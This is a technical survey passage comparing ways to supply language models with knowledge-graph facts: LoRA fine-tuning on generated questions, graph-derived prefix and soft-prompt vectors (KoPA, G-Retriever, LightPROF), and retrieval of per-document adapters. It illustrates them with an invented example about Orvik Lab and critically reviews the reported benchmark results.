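A triple has to be turned into text before a language model can train on it, most simply with a template. *GraphextQA* (2023) writes Wikidata triples in the form "{subject} has a {predicate} {object}", although it uses the results as model input, not as facts to memorise. On the Orvik graph, this template produces "Orvik Lab has a director Mara Voss", which is clumsy but clear, and "Mara Voss has a born in Tarn", which is ungrammatical. Using a separate template for each relation fixes the problem, as does asking a language model to write the sentences.

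The three Orvik triples can produce several kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Text | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Mara Voss was born in Tarn. | – |
| Question | Where was Mara Voss born? | Tarn |
| Paraphrase | What is Mara Voss's birthplace? | Tarn |
| Reversed question | Which laboratory does Mara Voss direct? | Orvik Lab |
| Multi-hop question | In which country was the director of Orvik Lab born? | Norland |

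With a statement, the model learns to predict every token. With a question, developers usually count only the answer. If q is the question and a is an answer of |a| tokens, training reduces

loss = −(1/|a|) × Σ log P(a_t | q, earlier tokens of a),

which is small when the model gives each token of the right answer a high probability. For LoRA, reducing the loss means adjusting A and B.

Paraphrases make the model less dependent on one wording. Reversed questions are useful because a model that has learned to name a laboratory's director often cannot name the laboratory when given the director. However, a reversed question can have several answers. "Who was born in Tarn?" has one for each person in the graph born there, so the program that writes the questions must first collect all the answers.

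A model can answer a multi-hop question correctly without connecting any triples if it memorised the question and its answer during training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) avoids this problem in an experiment on an invented knowledge graph. It uses four question templates to build seven training questions from the seven triples in each training sample. It builds none from the part of the graph reserved for testing, so a correct answer on that part must come from inference.

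In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) turned two entire medical graphs into questions, one on diabetes and one on the stomach disorder gastroparesis, each with about 6,000 triples. For every triple, a language model wrote a multiple-choice question about an imaginary patient, and a second model wrote out the reasoning. Two more models checked each item against the triple, and both had to approve it. If an item failed, the program tried again with the same triple, so that the training set covered the whole graph. Fonseka and Jha then trained a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on a second set of questions covering every triple.

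A good overall score on such a test can hide individual facts that the model never learned, so Fonseka and Jha tracked each triple separately. They used a language model to judge whether each failure came from a bad triple, a bad question or a real gap in the trained model's knowledge. For real gaps, they generated more questions and trained again. They added three questions for a triple that had newly started to fail, five for one that the model had learned and then lost, and seven for one that kept failing.

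After these repairs, the adapters answered 100% of the remaining test questions. That figure is somewhat inflated because the procedure removes triples that still fail after three attempts, even when a judge considers them valid. The questions also had only four options, and many covered textbook medicine that Qwen3-14B may already have known. For example, one asks which finding would establish a diagnosis of gastroparesis, and the answer is slow emptying of the stomach. The result is weaker evidence of how well adapters learn entirely new facts, like those on Orvik Lab.

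### Text and questions as training data

Training a model on text that contains a fact does not reliably enable it to answer questions about the fact. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about 256 films from 2023, most of which it knew little about. They continued until the model could predict almost every next token of the articles, but its accuracy on questions about the films rose only from 9.5% to 27.6%. Before this training, the model had answered 72.2% of the questions correctly with the article in its prompt.

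Part of the trouble is how articles present facts. The one on *Oppenheimer* says "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" without naming the film in that sentence, so the model has to work out from the surrounding text what she edited. Accuracy rose to 45.4% when Jiang and colleagues trained the model first on questions about other films, then on those questions mixed with the matching articles, and only then on the new articles. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached 62.7% with the same training, and 78.2% with the article in the prompt. The gap between training on the article and having it in the prompt was 27 points for the small model and 16 for the large one. It may be smaller still for the models of late 2026, but two models from 2023 are weak evidence for that.

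A knowledge graph avoids some of this trouble because a triple names both of its entities and a program can turn it directly into a question. Developers who start from documents have to create that structure themselves. Back and colleagues measured how much it helps.

PaperQA, a test by Back and colleagues, uses the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and 450 questions about them. GPT-4.1 rewrote each introduction as questions and answers, as summaries and as full-length paraphrases, and the team trained rank-16 adapters on different mixtures of these texts. GPT-4.1 also graded the answers from 0 to 10.

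| Training text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.187 | 4.587 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.893 | 5.409 | 1,401 |
| Original + 40 pairs | 6.300 | 5.371 | 1,841 |
| 8 summaries + 40 pairs | 6.380 | 5.662 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites + 40 pairs | 6.650 | 5.427 | 3,004 |
| All four kinds | 6.822 | 5.614 | 4,088 |

Among the single formats, questions and answers did best, followed by summaries, rewrites and the original text. Llama scored more than twice as high with the full mixture as with the original text. Qwen gained much less, and did best with summaries and questions. All the adapters had the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the larger mixtures' higher scores.

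As Back and colleagues acknowledge, question-answer pairs may have an advantage because the test also consists of questions. Some test questions were also probably close to training questions, since the 40 training questions and 30 test questions covered the same short introduction. That would matter little to a developer who can predict what users will ask, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well the model would answer unexpected questions.

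Questions written by GPT-4.1 also led to better scores than those the small models wrote for themselves. Simple templates can produce correct one-hop questions from a graph at almost no cost, so a strong model is mainly useful for writing paraphrases and harder questions.

Back and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same data, choosing the learning rate and number of steps separately for each. Scores rose clearly between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and between 8 and 14 billion, but hardly at all between 1.7 and 8 billion. This pattern is too uneven to extrapolate safely to much larger models.

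### KG-SFT: adding explanations from the graph

A graph can also improve existing training questions. *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes KG-SFT, a method that adds an explanation based on graph triples to each question-answer pair. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples with known answers.

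One of their examples asks which of two options, weight gain or persistent fever, is not a typical symptom of cancer. KG-SFT processes it in three stages:

1. The extractor finds the medical entities in the question and answers, then collects nearby triples and the paths between entities. One path runs from cancer to decreased resistance and from there to persistent fever.
2. The generator ranks this material by how well connected the entities are, with a head start for those named in the question. ChatGPT then writes an explanation from the ten highest-ranked items.
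3. The detector, a smaller language model, compares each sentence with the triples and marks any that seem to conflict for deletion. If more than 30% of the sentences conflict, ChatGPT writes the explanation again.

The detector makes mistakes too. In the cancer example, it rejects a sentence that links weight gain only to appetite, because of a triple in which appetite may cause weight gain, even though the two hardly contradict each other.

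Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on medical exam questions in six languages. Its average accuracy was 27.4% without training, 33.1% after training on 1,000 ordinary question-answer pairs and 41.8% after training on the same pairs with KG-SFT's explanations. When ChatGPT wrote explanations without any triples, the average was 38.5%, so the graph accounts for about 3 of the 9 points gained over ordinary pairs. The comparison with ordinary pairs is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained on those at one fifth of the learning rate they used for KG-SFT. With the full training sets, KG-SFT's advantage over ordinary pairs shrank to about 3 points.

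Turning the triples into prose improved average accuracy, which was 38.9% when the explanations were bare triples. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite for facts in a prompt. The two findings are compatible, since the prose in KG-SFT also explains how the triples lead to the answer.

KG-SFT is limited evidence that fine-tuning can store facts. Chen and colleagues found that only 0.01% of the explanations gave away answers to the test questions, so the gain did not come from memorising the facts in the test. More likely, the explanations taught the model to make better use of medical knowledge it already had, which was the researchers' stated aim. They also updated all the model's weights, so their results do not show whether a LoRA adapter would gain as much.

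### How much an adapter can hold

To measure storage directly, Back and colleagues needed facts that a model could not already know or work out. Their PhoneBook dataset uses questions and answers to pair invented names with invented phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every character is right. The second dataset, CounterFact, contains false statements that conflict with what the model has learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". Its score, efficacy, is the share of statements for which the model comes to prefer the new version to the old one. PhoneBook resembles adding triples to a graph, and CounterFact resembles changing existing ones.

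They trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B at ranks from 2 to 1,024, on between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of data. Higher ranks stored more. On CounterFact sets of 8,000 to 14,000 tokens, efficacy rose steadily with rank, though each increase tended to help less than the last.

At any given rank, accuracy stayed high as the training data grew, then fell sharply once the adapter reached its limit. It fell sooner at lower ranks. Overloading the adapter also impaired its recall of facts it would otherwise have held, so a developer who keeps adding facts to the training set could lose many of them.

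Back and colleagues then compared storage with size:

efficiency = T_max / N_params,

where T_max is the largest amount of data, in tokens, that an adapter can learn while its score stays above a chosen threshold, and N_params is its number of trained parameters. If doubling the rank doubled the capacity, efficiency would stay the same. Instead, it peaked at low ranks, around 4, and then declined. A rank-64 adapter holds more than a rank-4 adapter, but much less than 16 times as much. This makes several small adapters look attractive, provided that the system can pick the right one for each question.

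These amounts are small for a knowledge graph. A PhoneBook entry takes up perhaps 25 to 30 tokens, so the largest set in these experiments has only about 700 or 800 entries. Freebase is more than 100,000 times as large. Phone numbers are unusually hard to memorise because the digits can't be predicted from the name, so an adapter could probably hold more facts like "Mara Voss was born in Tarn". Still, these experiments provide no evidence that one adapter could hold a large graph.

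### A larger corpus: GRAFT

da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, gave LoRA a much larger load and compared it with full fine-tuning. GRAFT trains a model to name related scientific papers without searching an index. Its graph connects 11,359 papers on language processing that share a problem, a method, a result or a contribution. The model receives a short description of one paper and generates the first 12 tokens of a description of a related one. Those tokens serve as the related paper's identifier. Each paper has about 16 identifiers, for a total of 184,288, and a prefix tree like GCR's prevents the model from generating any others.

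The table shows recall@20, the share of a paper's related papers that appear among the first 20 results. The model was Llama 3.2 1B. A paper has 39 related papers on average, so even a perfect system could score only about 0.5.

| Training method | Recall@20 |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.169 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.205 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.217 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.230 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.237 |
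| Full fine-tuning | 0.322 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the last doubling, from 128 to 256, added only 0.007 to the score. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the task depends on memory and that adapters do not provide enough of it. Their tests of smaller models support this. With full fine-tuning, a model with 600 million parameters scored 0.248, and one with 360 million scored 0.089.

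The score measures more than memory, because the model must also identify which papers are related, and the test queries were papers that had never been used as queries in training. More training might also have narrowed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Da Silva and colleagues report one learning rate for LoRA and made only two passes through the data, whereas Back and colleagues trained their adapters on each phone number more than ten times. On present evidence, LoRA works for hundreds of new facts but falls well short of full fine-tuning for a collection as large as GRAFT's. Many companies' graphs probably fall between those sizes, where the best evidence is Fonseka and Jha's experiment with 6,000 triples, some of which their model may already have learned before fine-tuning.

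### Recalling facts and combining them

A model can learn all three Orvik triples and still fail to say in which country the laboratory's director was born. Retrieval puts all three in the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has to recall Mara Voss and then Tarn before it can answer "Norland".

Storage tests do not check for this. PhoneBook tests only single facts. A high score on CounterFact shows that a model now places Paris in Italy, but not that it also places the Eiffel Tower there. PaperQA includes questions about how a paper's argument fits together, but the adapters were trained on material about the same passage, and that material may have stated the connection outright.

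Chen and colleagues tested KG-SFT on three-hop questions from MetaQA, the film dataset. It raised accuracy to 64.5%, from 55.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. But GPT3Mix, which uses a language model to write more questions like the existing ones, reached 63.0% without using a graph. Much of the gain may therefore come from richer training data in general.

Fonseka and Jha train recall and reasoning in separate stages. After the adapter had learned the one-hop facts, they merged it into Qwen3-14B and trained the whole model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and reasoning that followed the path in the graph. They mixed one-hop and two-hop questions in this stage because, in early trials with two-hop questions alone, the model began to forget the single facts. They then tested it on questions of three to five hops, longer than any in training. Models whose one-hop errors had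 been repaired first gained more from the reinforcement learning than models whose errors remained. Reliable recall thus seems to help with reasoning, but Fonseka and Jha needed a second round of training, on all the model's weights, to get the full benefit.

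## The case for feeding the graph in as learned prefix vectors

A language model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. All its later steps work on those vectors, so a developer can also supply vectors that correspond to no word. Prefix methods feed in a graph this way. For the Orvik question, the model would receive a few learned vectors alongside the three triples, or instead of them.

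Supporters of prefix methods object that writing triples as text lengthens the prompt with every triple and puts the triples in an order, although a graph has none. A vector has a fixed length, and a program can calculate it directly from the graph's links. Prefix methods can also leave all the model's weights unchanged, although some add LoRA.

### Trained keys and values

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put trained vectors into the attention part of every layer. At each position in the text, attention calculates a query q, and compares it with a key k for that position and each earlier one. Every key has a matching value v. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query:

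Attention(q, K, V) = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

K and V are the keys and values stacked into matrices, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Prefix tuning places extra keys P_K and values P_V in front of the real ones. The result splits into two parts:

Attention(q, [P_K; K], [P_V; V]) = λ Attention(q, P_K, P_V) + (1 − λ) Attention(q, K, V),

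where λ is the share of the weight that falls on the prefix for this query. Training changes only the prefix.

In principle, a prefix could store a fact. One trained key might match queries from text about Mara Voss's birthplace, and its value might make "Tarn" more likely. But a prefix has little room for facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a prefix of ten positions has about 655,000 parameters, compared with 1.8 million for a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the feed-forward matrices.

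Li and Liang used prefixes to teach models tasks rather than facts. In one test, GPT-2 had to turn a table about a restaurant into a sentence, and the table contained all the facts. A prefix of 250,000 parameters on a 345-million-parameter model scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2. In another test, which used DBpedia triples as input, the prefix scored 45.6 on subjects missing from the training data, and full fine-tuning scored 27.7. A prefix can evidently teach a model to read triples, but these tests don't show whether a prefix can store them.

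A soft prompt is a simpler version, with trained vectors only at the input. The model calculates their keys and values in each layer as it would for ordinary words. When Li and Liang tried this on the restaurant task with ten vectors, BLEU fell to 62.2. The terms overlap. The 2021 survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* counts prefix tuning as a kind of soft prompt, and several graph methods with "prefix" in their names or descriptions add vectors only at the input.

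### KoPA: three vectors for one triple

KoPA (Knowledge Prefix Adapter) is one of these. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built it to judge whether a triple missing from a graph is true (*Making Large Language Models Perform Better in Knowledge Graph Completion*, 2023).

It starts by learning an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, for every entity and relation. This stage uses no language model. An older method called RotatE supplies a function F(h, r, t) that should be small for a true triple and large for a false one. For each true triple, the program makes 32 false ones by corrupting it, for example (Mara Voss, born in, Pell), and reduces

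loss = −log σ(γ − F(h, r, t)) − Σ pᵢ log σ(F(h′ᵢ, r′ᵢ, t′ᵢ) − γ).

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, γ is a fixed margin between true and false triples, and the weights pᵢ set how much each false triple counts. Training on every triple about Mara Voss adjusts the same 512 numbers, so her embedding comes to reflect her whole neighbourhood in the graph.

A language model can't use these embeddings directly, so a single trained matrix converts each one into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of a word vector in Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions. The vectors for head, relation and tail go at the front of the input, followed by an instruction and the same triple in words. Zhang and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained the matrix together with a rank-64 LoRA adapter so that the model would answer "true" or "false".

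The experiments used three graphs: UMLS, with 135 medical entities; CoDeX-S, with 2,034 entities from Wikidata; and FB15K-237N, with 13,104 from Freebase. Half the test triples were false, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | UMLS | CoDeX-S | FB15K-237N |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE, no language model | 92.1 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Alpaca, untrained | 52.6 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
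| Alpaca + LoRA, triple as text | 86.9 | 81.2 | 73.5 |
| Alpaca + LoRA, with neighbouring triples as text | 89.9 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| KoPA | 92.6 | 82.7 | 77.7 |

KoPA beats both RotatE and the text-only models, so the embeddings and the language model seem to complement each other. On UMLS, though, its lead over RotatE is about 7 of 1,322 test triples. PKGC, an older method based on BERT, is more accurate than KoPA on FB15K-237N, at 79.6%, although Zhang and colleagues, who report that result, state that KoPA has the best accuracy on all three graphs.

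Zhang and colleagues also tested KoPA on unseen entities. They picked a share of the entities in CoDeX-S, such as 10%, and removed every triple containing them from the language model's training. KoPA judged triples with those entities better than the two text-based versions did, and its accuracy fell less as the share grew. The trained matrix therefore works for entities it has not been trained on. It is less clear whether KoPA can handle an entity that is new to the graph, because they do not state whether they also removed these entities from the embedding stage. An entity with no triples at that stage would have a more or less random embedding.

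All of this concerns predicting missing triples, not answering questions. KoPA can classify a triple only if it is given the tail, so to find out where Mara Voss was born, a developer would have to submit every town in the graph and see which ones the model accepts. It accepts too many. On FB15K-237N, it accepted 94% of the true triples and about 39% of the false ones, the second figure being calculated from its precision and recall.

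### G-Retriever: a fetched subgraph as vector and text

KoPA's embeddings summarise the graph in advance, whereas G-Retriever looks up part of the graph for each question. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, first compare the question's wording with every entity and relation in the region around the seed. The closest matches earn prizes, and an algorithm searches for the connected subgraph S with the highest value of

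total prizes in S − C × number of edges in S,

where C is a fixed cost per edge. Since S must be connected, the algorithm can pick up a triple that doesn't resemble the question if it links two that do. On WebQSP, this cut the average region from 1,371 entities to 18, and its text from about 100,000 tokens to 610.

A graph neural network then encodes the subgraph. It starts with a vector for each entity's name and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the entity's neighbours. The average over all entities passes through a small network called a projector and becomes one soft-prompt vector, the graph token. G-Retriever also writes the subgraph out as text, so a frozen Llama 2 7B receives the same facts twice:

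input = [graph token; subgraph as text; question].

Training adjusts only the graph network and the projector. Trained this way, the system reached a Hits@1 of 70.5% on WebQSP, or 73.8% when He and colleagues added LoRA. Ordinary soft prompts scored 48.3%, but the comparison is uneven because they were paired with the unfiltered graph region, cut off at 512 tokens. Llama without fine-tuning scored 61.2% when given only the question.

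He et al. found that a single vector is a poor substitute for the text. They asked models about the objects in pictures, using a graph of each picture, and had them list the entities and links that supported the answer. They checked 100 responses by hand. When the model had only the vector, 31% of the entities and 12% of the links it listed were in the graph, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever. In one case, the vector-only model reported a deer in the bushes, where the graph had an elephant.

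### LightPROF: vectors in place of the text

*LightPROF* (Ao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger test of the idea because it leaves out the text of the triples. A small model first predicts how many hops the question needs. A program then collects all sequences of relations up to that length, starting from the seed, a language model ranks them, and the program fetches the matching paths.

A BERT-based encoder then compresses each path into one vector. It combines the names of the entities and relations with a structural part, which represents each triple as head + relation − tail. The minus sign makes (A, founded, B) differ from (B, founded, A). The vectors replace the graph in an otherwise ordinary prompt. Ao and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the encoder and a projector.

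| Model | WebQSP, Hits@1 | CWQ, Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B alone | 61.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2 7B with LightPROF | 71.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B alone | 66.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3 8B with LightPROF | 83.8 | 59.3 |

The prompts averaged 224 tokens. StructGPT, a system that retrieves triples as text over several turns, used 6,400 tokens per request with the same Llama 3 model and took about 40% longer on WebQSP.

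The Llama 3 scores are close to those of SubgraphRAG, which gave Llama 3.1 8B triples as text, although SubgraphRAG's scores were hit rates, a more lenient measure. Ao and colleagues did not give their model the same paths written as text, so their results show that vectors can deliver facts efficiently but not that they work better than text.

### Vectors inside the layers

Some methods add the graph's vectors further inside the model. *KnowLA* (Luo, Sun and colleagues) inserts an extra layer that mixes in the embeddings of entities mentioned in the text, and trains that layer together with LoRA. KG-Adapter, from 2024, attaches small trainable modules to the layers of a frozen model. These modules encode a subgraph retrieved for the question in two ways, one centred on its entities and the other on its relations, and the model combines the result with the text during processing. G-Retriever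 instead compresses the whole subgraph into a single vector, which enters the model only once, at the input.

For a developer whose facts change, the position of the vectors matters less than where their content comes from:

| Method | Where the vectors enter | Where the fact is | When a triple changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning, if used for facts | Every attention layer | Trained prefix | Retrain the prefix |
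| KoPA | Input | Embedding table and LoRA weights | Retrain the embeddings, and probably the rest |
| KnowLA | An added layer | Embedding table | Retrain the embeddings, and probably the rest |
| KG-Adapter | Existing layers | Fetched subgraph | Edit the graph |
| G-Retriever | Input | Fetched subgraph | Edit the graph |
| LightPROF | Input | Fetched subgraph | Edit the graph |

If someone corrects Mara Voss's birthplace from Tarn to Pell, G-Retriever and LightPROF will fetch the corrected triple and calculate new vectors from it without any training. In KoPA, the old triple has shaped the embeddings of both Mara Voss and Tarn, so they need retraining. That takes only minutes, but a fresh run changes every entity's embedding, so the matrix and LoRA adapter trained on the old embeddings must be retrained too. Retraining those took Zhang and colleagues between one and eight hours. Starting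 from the old embeddings and adjusting only a few might avoid this, but they did not try it.

Fetching a subgraph doesn't remove all need for training. Ao and colleagues' future work includes an encoder that works on unseen graphs without retraining. All these methods also need access to the model's internal vectors, so a developer cannot use them with a commercial model that accepts only ordinary prompts.

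### Does the structure add anything to the text?

KoPA and LightPROF both lose a little accuracy without structural information. On CoDeX-S, KoPA scored 82.7% with RotatE embeddings, 81.5% with random ones and 81.2% with none. The gap between RotatE and random embeddings is about 44 of 3,656 test triples. With embeddings from DistMult, which is weaker at this task on its own, KoPA scored 80.7%, lower than with no embeddings.

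When Ao and colleagues removed the structural part of LightPROF's encoder, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4% on WebQSP and from 59.3% to 58.1% on CWQ. A version that did not distinguish the head of a triple from its tail scored 83.7% on WebQSP, almost the same as the full system. With randomly chosen paths, however, WebQSP accuracy dropped to 53.4%, below the 66.8% that Llama 3 reached alone. The model clearly used the vectors' content, but most of that content was apparently the names of entities and relations.

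G-Retriever's ablation seemed to favour structure much more strongly. He et al. reported that WebQSP accuracy fell from 70.5% to 54.6% without the graph network and to 57.0% without the text, and concluded that the two complement each other. But to remove the graph network, they replaced the graph token with ten ordinary soft-prompt vectors, which also removed the projector, so either change could have caused the lower score.

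Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* by training a constant vector that passed through G-Retriever's projector but had no connection to any graph. This vector scored 71.3% on WebQSP, compared with 70.3% for their reproduction of the full system, and matched or slightly beat the reproduction on the other two datasets He and colleagues had used.

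This is because G-Retriever's graph tokens are nearly all the same. Di Francesco and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between tokens for different inputs, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and found averages between 0.985 and 0.998. The averages were between 0.42 and 0.69 before the projector, so the projector removes most of the differences. Replacing a WebQSP question's token with one calculated from a different graph lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the 1-point change they saw when they ran identical weights twice. Removing the subgraph's text lowered accuracy by 29 points.

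Even so, setting the token to zero lowered performance by about 60 to 82 points, depending on the dataset, because the model had come to depend on the part that all the tokens share. That part works like Li and Liang's prefix, which adapted GPT-2 to a task but held no facts about any particular restaurant.

Di Francesco and colleagues made the tokens differ by first training the graph network separately, and accuracy stayed competitive in most cases. They warn that distinct tokens still don't prove that the model uses the graph, since a token may encode only the question or a guess at the answer. They also found near-identical tokens in several later methods and with Qwen2.5-3B, but did not test a large model.

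*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result with newer models, including Llama 3 8B. The models answered questions about 1,000 invented subway networks, such as finding the shortest route using only air-conditioned lines. Every model received the subway network as text. Models that also had a graph neural network did no better on such questions than models with a plain soft prompt.

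Graph vectors helped when the text left out the links. In Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations, the task is to sort the papers by subject. Given each paper's text and a soft prompt, Llama 3 8B classified 28.7% of the papers correctly. Adding graph tokens from a method called GraphToken raised this to 86.7%. But a small graph network without a language model scored 87.3%, so the language model did not improve accuracy on this task. Graph vectors rarely have as much to add to retrieved triples, because each triple already states its link in words.

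## The case for combining training with retrieval

Developers can also combine retrieval with LoRA or other fine-tuning, using the training for different purposes. Some keep all the facts in the graph and train the model to search or read it. Others train the facts into an adapter and retrieve them too, so the model both memorises Mara Voss's birthplace and reads it in the prompt. A more radical design trains a separate adapter for each document or entity and retrieves adapters instead of text. For a question about Orvik Lab, the system would find the lab's adapter, add it to the model's weights and put no triples in the prompt.

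### Teaching a model to search

RoG and GCR both fine-tune a model to find paths. *GraphRAFT* (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025) fine-tunes a model to write database queries in Cypher, the query language of the graph database company Neo4j. Clemedtson and Shi work at Neo4j.

Correct queries are hard to collect, so GraphRAFT derives them from ordinary question-answer pairs. GPT-4o-mini identifies the entities in each training question. A program then runs many possible queries around those entities and ranks them by how many correct answers and how many total results they return. The top-ranked query becomes the training target for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that can already write Cypher. The queries in the paper's worked example extend at most two hops, too few to get from Orvik Lab to Norland.

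For each new question, the program lists the possible queries around the question's entities and, as in GCR, blocks any token that does not continue one of them. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then reads the results, including text descriptions of the entities, and picks the answers.

On STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical graph with 129,000 entities, GraphRAFT reached a Hits@1 of 63.7%. The best earlier system scored 40.9%. Without the second model, GraphRAFT scored 52.1%. Clemedtson and Shi also tested the query writer alone on a smaller sample, with different amounts of training:

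| Training questions used | Hits@1, tokens blocked | Hits@1, no blocking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| All | 44.2 | 43.8 |

Training on a tenth of the questions produced most of the gain, and blocking invalid tokens helped less as the number of training examples grew. The queries, which Clemedtson and Shi describe as provably correct, are guaranteed only to run and to use labels that exist in the graph, so a query can still be the wrong one for the question.

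*Deliberation on Priors* (2025) presents DP, which trains Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to plan relation paths, much as RoG does. DP's planner learns every shortest path to the answer instead of one path per question, as RoG's did. The change raised the F1 of the planned paths on CWQ from 49.8 to 71.1. A second round of training teaches the planner to avoid spoiled paths, such as those missing the last relation. For the Orvik question, "director, born in" would be spoiled because it stops at Tarn.

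A general model then chooses among the planned paths and checks the retrieved triples against the conditions in the question, such as a date or the type of answer wanted. If the question asks for a country and the path ends at a town, the model should reject that path and choose another. With GPT-4.1 as the general model, DP reached a Hits@1 of 86.7% on 500 WebQSP questions and 75.8% on 500 CWQ questions, compared with 71.0% and 53.0% for GPT-4.1 without the graph. Removing the check lowered DP's scores to 82.0% and 70.8%, a bigger drop than removing the second round of training caused. The experiments did not include an untrained planner, so it is unclear how much training as a whole contributed. DP also learns from shortest paths, which Cattaneo and colleagues showed can lead to the right answer for the wrong reason.

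In both GraphRAFT and DP, the graph still supplies the facts, so correcting a triple requires no retraining.

### Storing the facts and retrieving them too

In *KG2QA*, Luo, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a system to answer questions about telecommunications standards. They used DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, to generate 6,587 question-answer pairs from 288 standards documents and to extract a graph of 13,906 entities. They trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on most of the pairs and kept 809 for testing. To use the graph, a user types a keyword such as "IPv6", and the system fetches the triples attached to that entity and gives them to the model with the user's question.

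| Set-up | BLEU-4 | Judge's average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.9 | not tested |
| Original model + graph | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 66.9 | 0.791 |
| LoRA + graph | not tested | 0.813 |

The large rise in BLEU is weak evidence that the adapter learned facts, because BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. The original model took almost six times as long to finish the test, which suggests that it wrote much longer answers. Those would score lower on BLEU even if they were correct.

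Adding the graph raised the judge's score for factual accuracy from 0.773 to 0.805. The judge was DeepSeek V3, which had also written the reference answers and built the graph, and its instructions were to give credit for correct details missing from the reference. The bigger problem is that Luo, Wan and colleagues never tested the original model with the graph. Their results suggest that retrieval slightly improves the model with this adapter, but they don't show whether the adapter helps a model that already uses retrieval.

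### Retrieving adapters instead of text

Parametric RAG, from Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trains one small adapter per Wikipedia passage. The language model first rewrites the passage and writes three question-answer pairs about it. Training on this material produces a rank-2 adapter for the feed-forward matrices, which takes up 4.7 megabytes by their count. When a question arrives, an ordinary keyword search finds three passages, and the system adds their adapters to the weights:

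W = W₀ + α(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃),

where α is a fixed scale. The model then answers without reading the passages. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3 8B, as percentages:

| Question set | Passages in prompt | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |

The CWQ scores are not comparable with those of graph systems, because the answers had to come from Wikipedia text. For this model, adapters scored higher than passages on all four datasets, and combining the two scored highest. Results for smaller models were less consistent. With Llama 3.2 1B, adapters alone did worse than passages on CWQ. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding passages to the adapters lowered F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA from 30.3 to 26.3.

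In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on a graph. They trained a separate rank-8 adapter for Qwen3.5-2B on each of 150 films in MetaQA and tested each adapter on questions it had not seen in training. For relations with a single answer, such as director or release year, exact match rose from 0.7% to 25.0%. The adapters did store facts, but they still failed on most of these questions, even though each adapter covered only one film.

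A system also has to load the right adapter. In a test on 30 films, each film's own adapter scored 30.0%, while the adapter of the most similar other film scored 1.7%, the same as no adapter. Similar films usually have different directors, so a similar film's adapter doesn't help. If the question names the film, the system can find the right adapter by matching the title. But the Orvik question names only the laboratory, and if each entity had its own adapter, the birthplace would be stored in Mara Voss's adapter. The system would have to work out her name before it could load that adapter.

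Back and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters, with a selector that always loaded the right one. The eight adapters stayed accurate, but one rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters could not hold all the entries. They then gave each of the 15 papers in PaperQA its own adapter and chose among them by comparing the question with the papers' text. Wrong choices cancelled the benefit of splitting, and the system did worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. On two sets of long documents, three other ways of choosing adapters brought no consistent improvement.

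One way to reduce the risk of loading the wrong adapter is to merge the three most likely ones. The simplest method is to add them together, as Su and colleagues do in Parametric RAG, but this was by far the worst method in Back and colleagues' tests because three full-size changes move the weights too far. Dividing the sum by three fixed most of the problem. Addition may have worked for Su and colleagues because their adapters were smaller and had much less training.

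TIES was the most robust method. It discards each adapter's smallest changes, checks whether the remaining changes to each weight add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. With TIES, the merged adapters performed nearly as well as the single adapter trained on all the papers. Plain averaging was almost as good as TIES, while DARE, which discards changes at random, did worse.

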